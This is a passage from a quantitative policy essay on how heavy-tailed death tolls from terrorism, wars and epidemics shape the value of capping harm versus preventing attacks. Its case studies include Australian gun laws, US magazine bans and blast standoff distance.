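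This finding is better supported for civil wars than for interstate wars. The tendency of civil wars to de-escalate is slight, and 97 escalation factors from 18 interstate wars might be too few to reveal a tendency of the same strength. Simulations in which escalation factors don't depend on the size of the war provide some further support, because they come close to the sizes of interstate wars since 1823. However, the researchers had to multiply first-year deaths in civil wars by 20 to get realistic starting values, and the match was best when the simulated wars escalated about twice as fast as civil wars.

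Clauset and colleagues don't know what keeps civil wars from growing larger. They suggest that rebels run out of recruits and money, that a single country's population sets a limit, or that exhaustion and foreign pressure lead to settlements. Governments fighting each other, by contrast, can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. Foreign support may also remove the limit on a civil war. The Greek civil war of 1946–1949, in which other countries were heavily involved, killed 154,000 people in battle, about 2% of the population.

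Civil wars tend to de-escalate, which makes the very largest ones rarer but doesn't set a maximum. China's civil war killed more than a million people after 1946. For a hypothetical civil war in the United States that began in 2025, the model's most likely toll is about 10,000 battle deaths, but most of its forecasts range from 1,000 to a million. A firmer cap would have to limit the resources available to the two sides, for example by keeping other countries from joining or supplying them.

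### Spread from case to case

A disease or a computer worm spreads from one victim to the next. The reproduction number R, the average number of new cases each case causes, determines how large outbreaks get.

Antal and Krapivsky (2012), in *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages*, give an exact solution for a simple model in which infected people either infect someone else or recover, and infections happen R times as fast as recoveries. The same result follows from counting:

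1. The next event is an infection with probability R/(1 + R) and a recovery with probability 1/(1 + R).
2. An outbreak with n cases in total starts with one, so it consists of n − 1 infections and n recoveries. Any particular order of these events has probability R^(n−1)/(1 + R)^(2n−1).
3. Not every order is possible, because the outbreak ends as soon as nobody is infected. For an outbreak of three cases there are two possible orders. For large n there are about 4^(n−1)/(√π · n^(3/2)).
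4. Multiplying the number of orders by the probability of each gives

P(n) ≈ C · n^(−3/2) · q^n, where q = 4R/(1 + R)²

Here C depends on R but not on n. The first factor that contains n is a power law with α = 1.5. The second, q^n, is an exponential that eventually cuts the power law off. Since q equals 1 − ((1 − R)/(1 + R))², the exponential hardly matters for small outbreaks and takes over at a size of about

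n = ((1 + R)/(1 − R))²

Outbreaks several times larger than this cutoff almost never happen. When R is below 1, the average outbreak size is 1/(1 − R). The first case causes R others on average, those cause R², and so on, and 1 + R + R² + … adds up to 1/(1 − R).

| R | Average outbreak | Cutoff | Outbreaks with 100 or more cases | Outbreaks with 1,000 or more cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 cases | about 9 | 1 in 38 million | effectively none |
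| 0.9 | 10 cases | about 360 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,800 |
| 0.99 | 100 cases | about 40,000 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 75 |
| 1 | infinite | none | 1 in 18 | 1 in 56 |

At R = 1 the cutoff disappears. Every outbreak still ends eventually, but the tail exponent ζ is only 0.5, so the average size is infinite, and one outbreak in about 1,800 reaches a million cases. Above 1, an outbreak has a probability of 1 − 1/R of never stopping by itself, which is one half if R is 2. In reality, such an outbreak ends when it runs out of people to infect or when something lowers R.

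These figures assume an unlimited population. In a finite one, even an outbreak that begins at R = 1 slows down as fewer people remain to infect. Antal and Krapivsky show that the largest such outbreaks grow only as the population to the power 2/3, or on the order of 10,000 infections in a population of a million.

The exponent of 3/2 at R = 1 holds beyond this model, for any disease with a single stage of infection, as long as the number of people each case infects has a finite variance. The proof doesn't apply if a few cases infect so many others that the variance is infinite.

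Capping this kind of harm therefore requires lowering R. Reducing R from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the average outbreak ten times smaller and the cutoff about 110 times smaller. But it is hard to tell from small outbreaks whether R is low enough, because the size distributions for R = 0.99 and R = 1 are almost the same up to a few hundred cases. A defense that keeps R just below 1 can look successful for a long time and still allow an outbreak of tens of thousands of cases.

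Isolating cases quickly can lower R, the average number of new cases each case causes over its whole infectious period, as effectively as making each contact less risky. *Critical time-dependent branching process modelling epidemic spreading with containment measures* (Sun, Kryven and Bianconi, 2021) presents a model in which an outbreak stays limited if R is below one. If infectiousness stays constant and the length of the infectious period has such a heavy tail that its average is infinite, outbreaks can grow without limit however low the infectiousness is. Computers that stay infected for years because nobody cleans them could pose a similar problem.

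The limit applies to each chain of infection separately, so an attacker who starts 1,000 chains at once with R at 0.9 will cause about 10,000 cases on average, or 10 per chain.

### Systems designed for common shocks

Large events can result from how defenders distribute their protection, as well as from how attackers organize and how harm spreads. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that a system designed to withstand common shocks with few resources will be vulnerable to rare ones, and that the damage it suffers will follow a power law.

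One example is a forest on a grid, where a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive and knows where sparks usually land. Firebreaks take up space that could hold trees, so the best design concentrates them where sparks are common. Most fires then burn a small patch, but an occasional spark where sparks are rare and firebreaks are few burns a very large one.

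Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of this model exactly. The best patch is four times as large where sparks are one-eighth as likely. If the likelihood of sparks falls off as a two-dimensional bell curve, fire sizes follow a power law with α = 5/2.

*Re-inventing Willis* criticizes Carlson and Doyle because a more general version of their model produces a power law only by assuming other power laws. In the forest example, though, one of those assumptions follows from geometry, since the length of firebreak around a patch grows as the square root of its area.

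The design fails badly if the shocks change. Carlson and Doyle found that if sparks land evenly across a forest designed for sparks that follow a bell curve, large fires become more common than small ones. A single gap in a firebreak also lets a fire spread to the next patch. An attacker could do more damage than evenly spread sparks by striking the largest unprotected patch.

There is little evidence that this mechanism explains real attacks. Carlson and Doyle discuss road traffic, computer networks, power grids and living organisms, but they don't test the model on attacks. The model's exponent of 5/2 is close to terrorism's 2.4, but the model fits actual forest fires poorly. Newman and colleagues note that it predicts a tail exponent ζ of 1.5, while the measured value is about 0.5. The mechanism is more useful as a warning about defenses designed around past attacks than as an explanation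 of terrorism's death tolls.

Limiting the largest events can require only a small loss in average performance. Newman and colleagues redesigned a model forest for an owner who minds one huge fire more than many small ones with the same total damage. The new design made the largest patches of trees smaller and eliminated fires that burn the whole forest. The average share of the forest that survived fell from 90.4% to 90.0%, or to 88.8% for a more cautious owner. They warn that the loss could be larger in other systems.

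Dividing responsibility can also make a system less fragile. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) split the forest among many owners, each protecting only their own part. With more owners, the firebreaks matched the usual pattern of lightning less closely, but the forest coped better when the pattern changed. With an intermediate number of owners, the forest did fairly well in both respects.

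### Different mechanisms, similar curves

The exponent alone isn't enough to identify which mechanism produced the data. The models of merging cells and of a well-designed forest both give α = 5/2, and the model of a race between planning and policing can give the same value if its two rates are in the right proportion. Outbreaks at R = 1 have an exponent of 1.5, close to the 1.53 that Clauset found for interstate wars. But Clauset and colleagues can also reproduce the sizes of those wars with escalation alone, and the merging model gives 1.5 if large groups hold together well.

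The differences matter to a defender because breaking up more terrorist cells leaves the tail unchanged if severity comes from cells merging, but makes it lighter if severity comes from long planning. Deciding between these explanations takes data on how events develop, such as how long plots take, how many people join them and how many plots fail at each stage. In epidemics, investigators can trace infections from one person to the next, but systematic records of how terrorist groups work are extremely scarce.

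Even if a mechanism fits past events, it isn't enough to establish how large an event could get. That maximum depends on the number of available recruits in the merging model, on what weapons can do in the planning model, and on the number of people who can catch the disease in the outbreak model. We can estimate these limits from past attacks only if some attacks came close to them, and a new weapon could change them.

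## How much harm does a cap remove, compared with stopping more attempts?

Halving the number of successful attacks halves the expected deaths, whatever the shape of the tail. A cap changes only the few attacks that would have exceeded it, so its value depends on how much of the harm those attacks cause, which depends on the tail exponent ζ.

### Average severity under a cap

Suppose a cap at C deaths works perfectly. An attack that would have killed more than C people kills exactly C, and smaller attacks kill as many as before. The new average follows in four steps:

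1. The average number of deaths equals the share of attacks that kill at least one person, plus the share that kill at least two, plus the share that kill at least three, and so on. If three attacks kill 1, 2 and 6 people, the shares are 1, then 2/3, then 1/3 four times. They add up to 3, which is the average.
2. A cap at C ends this sum after C terms. In the example, a cap at 3 leaves 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3.
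3. In a power-law tail that starts at x_min, every attack kills at least x_min people. The first x_min terms are therefore all 1, and they add up to x_min. Beyond that point, the share of attacks that kill at least x people is (x/x_min)^(−ζ).
4. The rule for the area under a power curve gives the sum of those shares from x_min to C. It is x_min · (1 − R^(1−ζ)) / (ζ − 1), where R = C/x_min.

Adding the results of steps 3 and 4 gives

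average = x_min · (ζ − R^(1−ζ)) / (ζ − 1)

If ζ is above 1, the term R^(1−ζ) shrinks toward zero as the cap rises, and the average approaches ζ · x_min / (ζ − 1). If ζ is below 1, the same term grows without limit, and so does the average. (At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and the average is x_min · (1 + ln R).)

The terrorism-like case uses Clauset and Woodard's estimate of the exponent, ζ = 1.4, and a tail that starts at 10 deaths. Without a cap, the average is 10 × 1.4 / 0.4 = 35 deaths. With a cap at 100, R is 10 and R^(−0.4) is about 0.4, so the average is 10 × (1.4 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 25. The war-like case uses Clauset's estimate for wars between states, ζ = 0.53, and a tail that starts at 7,061 battle deaths. This case needs an upper limit even before a cap is applied, because the average would otherwise be infinite. The table uses a guess of 100 million, about six times the battle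 deaths of the Second World War.

| Case | Limit on one event | Average deaths per event | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism-like | none | 35 | |
| Terrorism-like | 10,000 | 33 | 5% |
| Terrorism-like | 1,000 | 31 | 11% |
| Terrorism-like | 100 | 25 | 28% |
| War-like | 100 million | 1.33 million | |
| War-like | 10 million | 447,000 | 67% |
| War-like | 1 million | 146,000 | 89% |

For terrorism, halving the number of attacks saves more lives than capping deaths per attack at either 100 or 1,000. Among attacks that kill at least 10 people, those that kill 100 or more cause 40% of the deaths, but a cap at 100 prevents only 28%, because each of those attacks still kills 100 people. The cap would have to be 24 deaths to save as many lives as halving the number of attacks. This comparison favors the cap because it leaves out attacks that kill fewer than 10 people, which make up more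 than 90% of deadly attacks and which a cap at 100 wouldn't affect.

The margin of error in the exponent doesn't change this result. A cap at 100 prevents 39% of the deaths if ζ is 1.3 and 21% if it is 1.5. It would prevent half only if ζ were about 1.2. If the log-normal describes the tail better than the power law, very large attacks are rarer and a high cap prevents fewer deaths.

For wars, by contrast, a cap removes more harm than halving the number of wars. Only about 7% of the wars in this tail would kill a million or more soldiers, but stopping each of those at a million deaths removes 89% of the expected deaths (85% to 92% within the exponent's margin of error). Halving the number of wars removes 50%, as would lowering the limit from 100 million deaths to 23 million.

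Caps therefore matter most when ζ is below 1. In the terrorism-like case, raising the limit from 10 to 100 deaths adds 15 deaths to the average, raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds 6, and raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 2.4. Most of the harm comes from attacks near the start of the tail, and only prevention reduces their number. In the war-like case, each tenfold increase in the limit adds about three times as much as the one before, so most of the harm comes from wars close to the limit, whatever the limit is. With a limit of 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, the average would be 10.5 million deaths instead of 1.33 million.

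A cap also makes the average easier to measure. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) point out in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that when ζ is between 1 and 2, a true average exists, but the average of past events approaches it extremely slowly. They calculate that with an exponent of about 1.13, it would take 10^14 observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve. The uncapped average of 35 deaths is therefore unreliable, even though it is finite. With a cap at 100, the standard deviation is only 22 deaths, and the average of 100 attacks would usually be within about 4 deaths of the true figure.

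### The largest event

More attempts raise the worst case as well as the total. Among n events, the expected number that reach size x is n · (x/x_min)^(−ζ). Setting this equal to 1 gives the size that about one event should reach:

largest ≈ x_min · n^(1/ζ)

This estimate is rough, since the largest event exceeds it about 63% of the time. For the 994 attacks in Clauset and Woodard's tail, it gives about 1,400 deaths, while the deadliest attack killed 2,749 people. For the 51 wars in Clauset's tail, it gives about 12 million battle deaths, while the Second World War had 16.6 million.

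With ten times as many events, the largest one is about 5 times as large if ζ is 1.4, and 77 times as large if ζ is 0.53. For ten times as many wars, the formula gives a largest war with 900 million battle deaths, more than a tenth of humanity. The power law would probably stop holding long before that point, but nobody knows where.

With a perfect cap, total expected harm grows only in proportion to the number of attacks. How well a cap compensates for more attacks again depends on the exponent. In the terrorism-like case, 1,000 attacks without a cap cause 35,000 expected deaths, while 10,000 attacks capped at 100 deaths each cause 250,000. In the war-like case, if the number of wars rises tenfold but the limit on deaths per war falls from 100 million to 1 million, expected deaths rise by only about 10%.

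### Leaks

Real caps sometimes fail, and the leak rate q is the share of events in which they do. In the terrorism-like case with a cap at 100 deaths, a leak rate of 1% raises the average only from 25.0 to 25.1 deaths. But in the war-like case, if a cap at a million deaths fails 1% of the time and only world population limits the wars that escape it, those wars cause 42% of all expected deaths. With ζ below 1 and no other limit, even a tiny leak rate would make the average infinite again.

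For events that must never happen, the more useful figure is the chance of at least one. Let N be the number of attempts in a year and s the share of them that would be catastrophic without a cap:

1. Each attempt leads to a catastrophe with probability s × q.
2. The chance that none of the N attempts does is (1 − sq)^N, which is very close to exp(−Nsq) when sq is small.
3. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is therefore 1 − exp(−Nsq).

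With 1,000 attempts a year, one in 1,000 of them potentially catastrophic, and a leak rate of 1%, Nsq is 0.01 and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%. Without a cap, it would be 63%. Ten times as many attempts would raise the capped risk to 9.5% a year, and defenders would have to reduce the leak rate to 0.1% to bring it back to 1%. A catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 69 years at a yearly risk of 1%, and after 7 years at 9.5%.

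By this measure, a cap that works 99% of the time does as much good as stopping 99% of attempts. Security services foiled only 68% of plots by adults between 2022 and 2025. A cap can therefore do more than stopping attempts to avoid a catastrophe, even when it does less to reduce total deaths from terrorism.

All three inputs are guesses. Records of past attacks give some idea of N, but not of how many people would try if AI made catastrophic weapons easier to build. The power law implies that about one deadly terrorist attack in 8,400 kills 1,000 people or more, so setting s at one in 1,000 assumes that attackers become considerably more capable. Records give no value for q, because a cap's failure rate can't be measured until it has faced a catastrophic attack. The yearly chance is 0.01% if s and q are both ten times lower than assumed, and 63% if both are ten times higher.

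The formula also assumes that the cap fails independently in each attack, but a single flaw could disable it everywhere at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the cap stops working altogether. The chance of at least one catastrophe then stays below 1% a year, however many attempts there are. But with 10,000 attempts, there would be roughly ten catastrophes in a year when the cap failed. Attackers can also look for leaks and copy one that worked. Those capable of planning a catastrophe are probably the best at finding a way around the cap, so its success against ordinary attacks may be a poor guide to q.

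Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modeled what happens when biotechnology gives thousands or millions of people the power to end civilization. Even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave, the median survival time was decades to centuries. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives figures from the same kind of calculation for the roughly 180,000 people who wrote five or more scientific articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilization, half of all such civilizations would be gone within 3.8 years. If the work also required money and equipment that only 2,755 organizations had, the median survival time would be 251 years.

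The number of authors comes from a count, but the one-in-a-million chance is an assumption, as is the idea that people who publish on genetic techniques could build such a plague. In this model, containment that stopped 99% of the plagues would lengthen the median time from 3.8 years to about 385. The risk would still never go away, because the calculation treats every year as equally dangerous.

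### Irreversible harm

An average treats one event that kills a billion people as no worse than a million events that kill a thousand each. That is hard to defend if the world could recover from the small events but not from the large one.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that such cases call for a different rule. They distinguish local harm, which doesn't spread, from harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, which they call ruin. A gambler who loses everything can't return to the game, however good the later odds would have been. Local harm is suitable for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For ruin, they give two reasons to avoid the risk at almost any cost:

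- Small risks add up. Someone who accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, survives and accepts it again, indefinitely, will eventually be ruined with certainty.
- The harm is infinite. Destroying everything is worse than ten times destroying a tenth of it, because it also ends the future. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every finite benefit.

The distinction fits the difference between a bomb and a pandemic well, but both reasons are weaker than they look. Small risks add up to certainty only if they don't shrink fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total risk over all future time is only 18%. Treating a loss as infinite also makes it impossible to compare imperfect defenses. Caps with leak rates of 1% and 0.1% both leave an infinite expected loss, even though the second is ten times safer. Taleb and colleagues do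 allow people to treat some risks as practically zero, such as natural variations that the Earth has survived for billions of years, but this exception doesn't cover a new weapon, which has no such record.

The economist Martin Weitzman got an infinite result without assuming infinite harm at the start. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he named the dismal theorem. Its reasoning applies to any catastrophe that could drive human consumption close to zero:

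1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Economists measure how much more with a number called relative risk aversion. If it is 2, cutting consumption in half makes an extra dollar worth four times as much.
2. Nobody knows the true spread of possible outcomes, and people have to estimate it from limited data. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the distribution a power-law tail, even if the true distribution is a bell curve.
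3. As the size of a disaster (measured on a logarithmic scale) grows, its probability falls as a power of the size, but the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially. The exponential always wins in the end.
4. The expected value of a dollar saved for the future is therefore infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything to reduce the risk.

The infinity arises because, as disasters get larger, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than their probability falls. Suppose that the probability falls as the tenth power of the size, that consumption shrinks to e^(−size) of its present level, and that risk aversion is 2. Doubling the size from 10 to 20 then makes the disaster about 1,000 times less likely but makes an extra dollar worth 485 million times as much. At size 10, though, consumption is already below 0.005% of its present level, which is too little for anyone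 to survive.

Weitzman recognized this and set a floor under consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If society values its survival at 100 times its yearly consumption, which is roughly how people value their own lives, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If the figure is 1,000, the floor is 0.1%, and an extra dollar there is worth 100 times as much as at the 1% floor. The floor removes the infinity, but the result depends on a number that nobody knows. The climate probabilities are also guesses. Weitzman assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

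William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover many real uncertainties. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the objections in detail. One concerns an asteroid that would destroy the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under the theorem's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000, but real societies accept tiny risks of destruction if removing them is ruinously expensive.

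Nordhaus also shows that a heavy tail alone doesn't make the expected value infinite. In a simplified version of the theorem, risk aversion must also be more than 1 plus the exponent of the tail. He estimated the exponent at about 3, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Risk aversion would then have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

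This evidence is weaker than his conclusion suggests. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate of the exponent is only 2.4, with a large margin of error, and the most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia. An exponent of 2.4 lowers the threshold to 3.4, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives for estimates of risk aversion. A country in collapse can also get help from the rest of the world, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

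Another of his objections, which matters more for defense, is that even an infinite expected loss doesn't affect the choice between policies if none of them changes the chance of the worst outcomes. A defender should therefore consider how much a measure changes the tail as well as how bad the tail is.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but argued that replacing infinity with a large number doesn't solve the problem, because the number depends on exactly where the analyst cuts off the tail. Later work found that this sensitivity varies. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, survey this research, including a model by Newbold and Daigneault in which society pays to eliminate all warming. If consumption can't fall below 0.5% of its present level, it is worth paying 10% of consumption a year. The figure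 reaches 99% only if the floor is one ten-millionth of the present level. A finite answer can still call for drastic action. In one standard climate model, eliminating carbon emissions costs 7.4% of world output, so a society willing to pay 10% would do it.

Infinite willingness to pay to avoid a catastrophe is no guide to dividing money among several threats. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10% of its output to avoid if it were the only one. Avoiding all of them would cost 120% of output. His examples of catastrophes include nuclear terrorism, biological terrorism and a highly contagious virus. Pindyck also shows that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a distribution without a heavy tail can sometimes justify more spending than one with a heavy tail, because moderately bad outcomes then matter more.

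Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about waiting. Nordhaus expected people to learn how dangerous the climate is and correct course. Weitzman answered that this works only if the damage can be reversed in time, and that about 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years. Conte and Kelly report that in models with learning, there is generally time to correct course on climate. With an epidemic or a computer worm, there may be only days, so a response that begins after the danger is clear has to work much faster than the harm spreads.

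The debate supports treating irreversible harm separately, but not giving it infinite weight. Expected deaths are a reasonable guide for attacks that society can recover from, and the cap formula applies to them. To compare defenses against a catastrophe that society can't recover from, a defender can use its probability, 1 − exp(−Nsq), and the sum of that probability over the years, without assigning a value to the end of civilization.

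According to Weitzman, one legitimate way to avoid the dismal theorem is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. A physical cap provides that knowledge if defenders have good reason to believe it holds even in the worst attacks. Research described by Conte and Kelly leads to a similar condition. In that research, Horowitz and Lange asked how much a society should save for a possible catastrophe if its means of saving might fail. If those means are reliable enough in the worst cases, the society should save a limited amount. As they become less reliable, it should save more, until it should save everything it has.

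## What has kept successful attacks from killing more people?

Some existing measures can limit the harm from a physical attack without having to stop it. Gun laws limit how fast an attacker can shoot, barriers keep bombs away from buildings, and emergency care saves people who would otherwise die of their wounds. It is hard to establish how well these measures work because the attacks that would test them are rare.

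### Australia's limit on rapid fire

On 28 April 1996 a man with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people and wounded 23 at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement, which banned most civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, and bought back hundreds of thousands of guns. A semi-automatic rifle loads the next round by itself, while a bolt-action rifle requires the shooter to work a handle between shots. Slower fire gives people more time to escape or intervene, so the ban caps the severity of attacks.

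*Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013* (Chapman, Alpers and Jones, 2016) counts 13 shootings that killed at least five victims between 1979 and 1996, and none from 1997 to May 2016. *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports that Chapman and other researchers put the odds of a 22-year gap arising by chance at one in 200,000. By a simpler calculation, if 13 shootings fell at random over 40 years, the chance that all of them came in the first 18 would be (18/40)^13, or about one in 32,000.

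Both calculations treat mass shootings as independent of each other. If shootings come in clusters, perhaps because some shooters copy others, a long gap is much less surprising. Samara McPhedran, an Australian researcher quoted by Medical Xpress, suggested that the quiet years after 1996 may have been a return to what was normal before 1987.

The calculations also count shootings that a ban on rapid-fire guns could not have affected. According to *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* (2025), six of the 13 shootings were sprees that someone could have carried out with any type of gun, and the killers in five others used types that the law did not ban. That leaves two shootings, and the chance that two random events both fall in the first 18 of 40 years is 20%.

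The reforms as a whole may still have worked, because they also required gun registration and locked storage and stopped accepting self-defense as a reason for a licence. These measures could have kept guns of any type away from some killers. But they work by preventing attacks, so their success would not be evidence for the part of the law that limited severity. Predavec, Grundy and Campbell (2025) report in *Australian gun control* that Australia now has more guns than ever, so a lasting reduction in the number of guns can't be the explanation.

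Other critics doubt that the reforms had any effect on massacres. In a critique that Bryan Finlay submitted to a Tasmanian parliamentary inquiry, the American criminologist Gary Kleck argues that mass shootings were extremely rare before 1996 and unlikely to become common anyway. But one every 17 months was not that rare for a country with fewer than 20 million people. A stronger objection is that mass shootings were already declining before the law, as Ramchand and Saunders note in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*. The gap between mass shootings ended in May 2018, two months after the one-in-200,000 figure appeared, when a man in Western Australia shot six members of his family.

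On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people and wounded 40 at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Bevan's *How Bondi shooters gained access to now-banned guns* reports that one of them fired about eight times without reloading, using a shotgun he apparently owned legally. Australia's 1996 rules sorted guns mainly by loading mechanism. They restricted pump-action shotguns but not straight-pull ones, which load the next round when the user pulls back a handle on the side. Straight-pull shotguns reached the Australian market around 2018. Security analyst John Coyne, quoted in Newswav's *Australia has a reputation for strict gun laws*, said that buyers who couldn't get semi-automatics chose straight-pull guns because they were nearly as fast.

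New South Wales passed a law ten days after the attack (International IDEA, *Mass shooting leads to tougher gun and hate speech laws*, 2025). The NSW Government's announced plan limits magazines for the most widely held types of gun to between five and ten rounds, where there had been no limit, and limits most owners to four guns. A limit on rounds is harder to evade with a new loading mechanism. Political support for the restrictions may not last, though. The state's buyback was due to start on 2 November 2026 (The Straits Times, *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack*, 2026), and within two weeks of that date *‘Something has failed’* (The Queenslander, 2026) described a push in parliament to repeal the restrictions.

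### Why small numbers hide a cap

The Bondi gunmen killed fewer than half as many people as the Port Arthur gunman, but that difference is very weak evidence about whether slower guns limited the harm. With terrorism's tail exponent of 1.4, only three in ten attacks that kill at least 15 people kill 35 or more, so an attack like Bondi would usually have killed fewer people than Port Arthur even with faster guns.

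The same tail determines how many attacks it takes to tell whether a cap works. Suppose a measure limited every terrorist attack to fewer than 100 deaths. Without it, 4% of attacks that kill at least 10 people would reach 100, so there would be a 5% chance that 74 such attacks in a row all stayed below 100. Terrorists worldwide carried out 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths between 1968 and 2007. At that rate, testing a worldwide cap would take about three years. Australia has had two shootings with at least 10 deaths since 1979, which is too few for such a test.

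Comparing average death tolls doesn't solve the problem, because one event can decide the result. The Port Arthur shooting alone accounted for 35 of the 104 deaths in Australia's 13 mass shootings before the reforms.

### Limits on magazines

The United States has far more mass shootings to study, and some of its states limit the capacity of magazines, which feed cartridges into a gun. Most laws define a large-capacity magazine as one that holds more than 10 rounds. Someone who fires 100 rounds has to change magazines nine times if each holds 10, but three times if each holds 30. Each change is a pause in which people can run, hide or tackle the shooter, although a shooter with several loaded guns can shorten the pauses.

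Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway (2019), in *The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings, 1990–2017*, found 69 US shootings with at least six victims killed. The 44 in which the killer used a large magazine had 11.8 deaths on average, and the 16 without one had 7.3, a difference of 62%. (They could not determine the magazine size in the other nine.)

Much of that difference comes from two attacks, in Las Vegas and Orlando, in which gunmen killed 58 and 49 people. Without them, it falls to about 36%. The median death tolls are 8 and 7. This pattern could arise because large magazines matter most in the largest shootings, which are the ones a cap should affect, or because the most determined killers choose the largest magazines. Klarevas and colleagues think both are true.

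They also compared places and years with a ban to those without one, counting every state as having a ban from 1994 to 2004, when a federal ban was in force.

| 1990–2017 | No ban | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Shootings per billion people per year | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| Of these, with a large magazine | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Of these, without one | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Deaths per shooting | 10.9 | 8.2 |

The rate of shootings without large magazines was almost the same in both groups, so the difference doesn't seem to come from more violence overall in states without bans. Part of the lower rate may also reflect less deadly shootings rather than fewer shootings. If a shorter burst of fire lowers the toll from seven deaths to four, the shooting drops out of the data.

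The size of the effect is still very uncertain. The unadjusted difference in deaths per person was 67%. After Klarevas and colleagues adjusted for income, age, gun ownership and other factors, their model implied that bans reduce deaths in these shootings by 97%, which is too large to be believable for laws that people can evade by driving to another state. The researchers warn that a study of so few events can overestimate an effect. When they separated state bans from the federal ban, the link between state bans and all shootings of this size was no longer statistically significant.

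Other studies have found mixed results. A policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute (2021) links gun permit laws to fewer mass public shootings and magazine bans to fewer victims, as one would expect if permits prevent attacks and magazine limits reduce the harm they do. Webster, McCourt and colleagues, in *Evidence concerning the regulation of firearms design, sale, and carrying*, found that both kinds of law were associated with fewer fatal mass shootings between 1984 and 2017. *Impact of Firearm Surveillance on Gun Control Policy* found fewer deaths during the federal assault weapons ban but could not separate the ban's effect from that of the magazine limits in the same law. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* found no change in death rates after magazine limits or other gun laws between 1974 and 2020.

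Rosanna Smart, an economist at RAND, told Governing that magazine bans were the only policy with even limited evidence of reducing mass public shootings. "Limited" ranks below the two strongest grades in RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). The final edition of the review drew on 207 studies, but RAND (2026) still considers rigorous research lacking in many areas. Magazine limits probably reduce the severity of some shootings, but no study reliably estimates by how much.

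### Distance, structure and cockpit doors

Physics gives a firmer basis for limiting the harm from bombs. Engineers compare explosions by their scaled distance,

Z = R / W^(1/3)

where R is the distance in meters and W is the weight of the explosive in kilograms of TNT. Explosions with the same Z produce the same peak pressure. A building twice as far from a bomb therefore faces the same peak pressure from one eight times as heavy. Bollards, walls and closed streets provide that distance whether or not anyone recognizes the vehicle as a threat.

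A truck bomb destroyed much of the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. Fourteen months later, another exploded outside Khobar Towers, a housing complex for US airmen in Saudi Arabia.

| | Oklahoma City, 1995 | Khobar Towers, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated bomb size in TNT | 1,800 kg | 2,300 to 9,000 kg |
| Distance to the building | about 5 m | about 25 m |
| Scaled distance Z | 0.4 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
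| Damage to the building | large part collapsed | front wall torn off |
| Deaths | 168 | 19 |

The bomb at Khobar Towers was larger than the one in Oklahoma City, possibly five times as large, but it killed about a ninth as many people. Distance was one reason, and the building's structure was another. The apartment block's concrete walls and floors were tied together so that the loss of one part would not bring down the rest. In Oklahoma City, the blast destroyed a few street-level columns that supported many of the floors above. Guards at Khobar had also seen the truck and begun to evacuate the building, which saved some lives.

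The building's collapse caused most of the deaths in the Oklahoma City bombing. The state health department found that 87% of the people in the collapsed part died (153 of 175), compared with 5% of those elsewhere in the building (10 of 186). If the death rate had been 5% throughout, about 20 people inside would have died instead of 163. That difference overstates how many lives a stronger frame could have saved, because the people in the collapsed part were also closest to the bomb.

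Protecting one building doesn't protect its neighbors. When al-Qaeda bombed the US embassy in Nairobi in 1998, the embassy's concrete frame stood but an office building next door collapsed. Most of the 213 dead were Kenyans who didn't work at the embassy.

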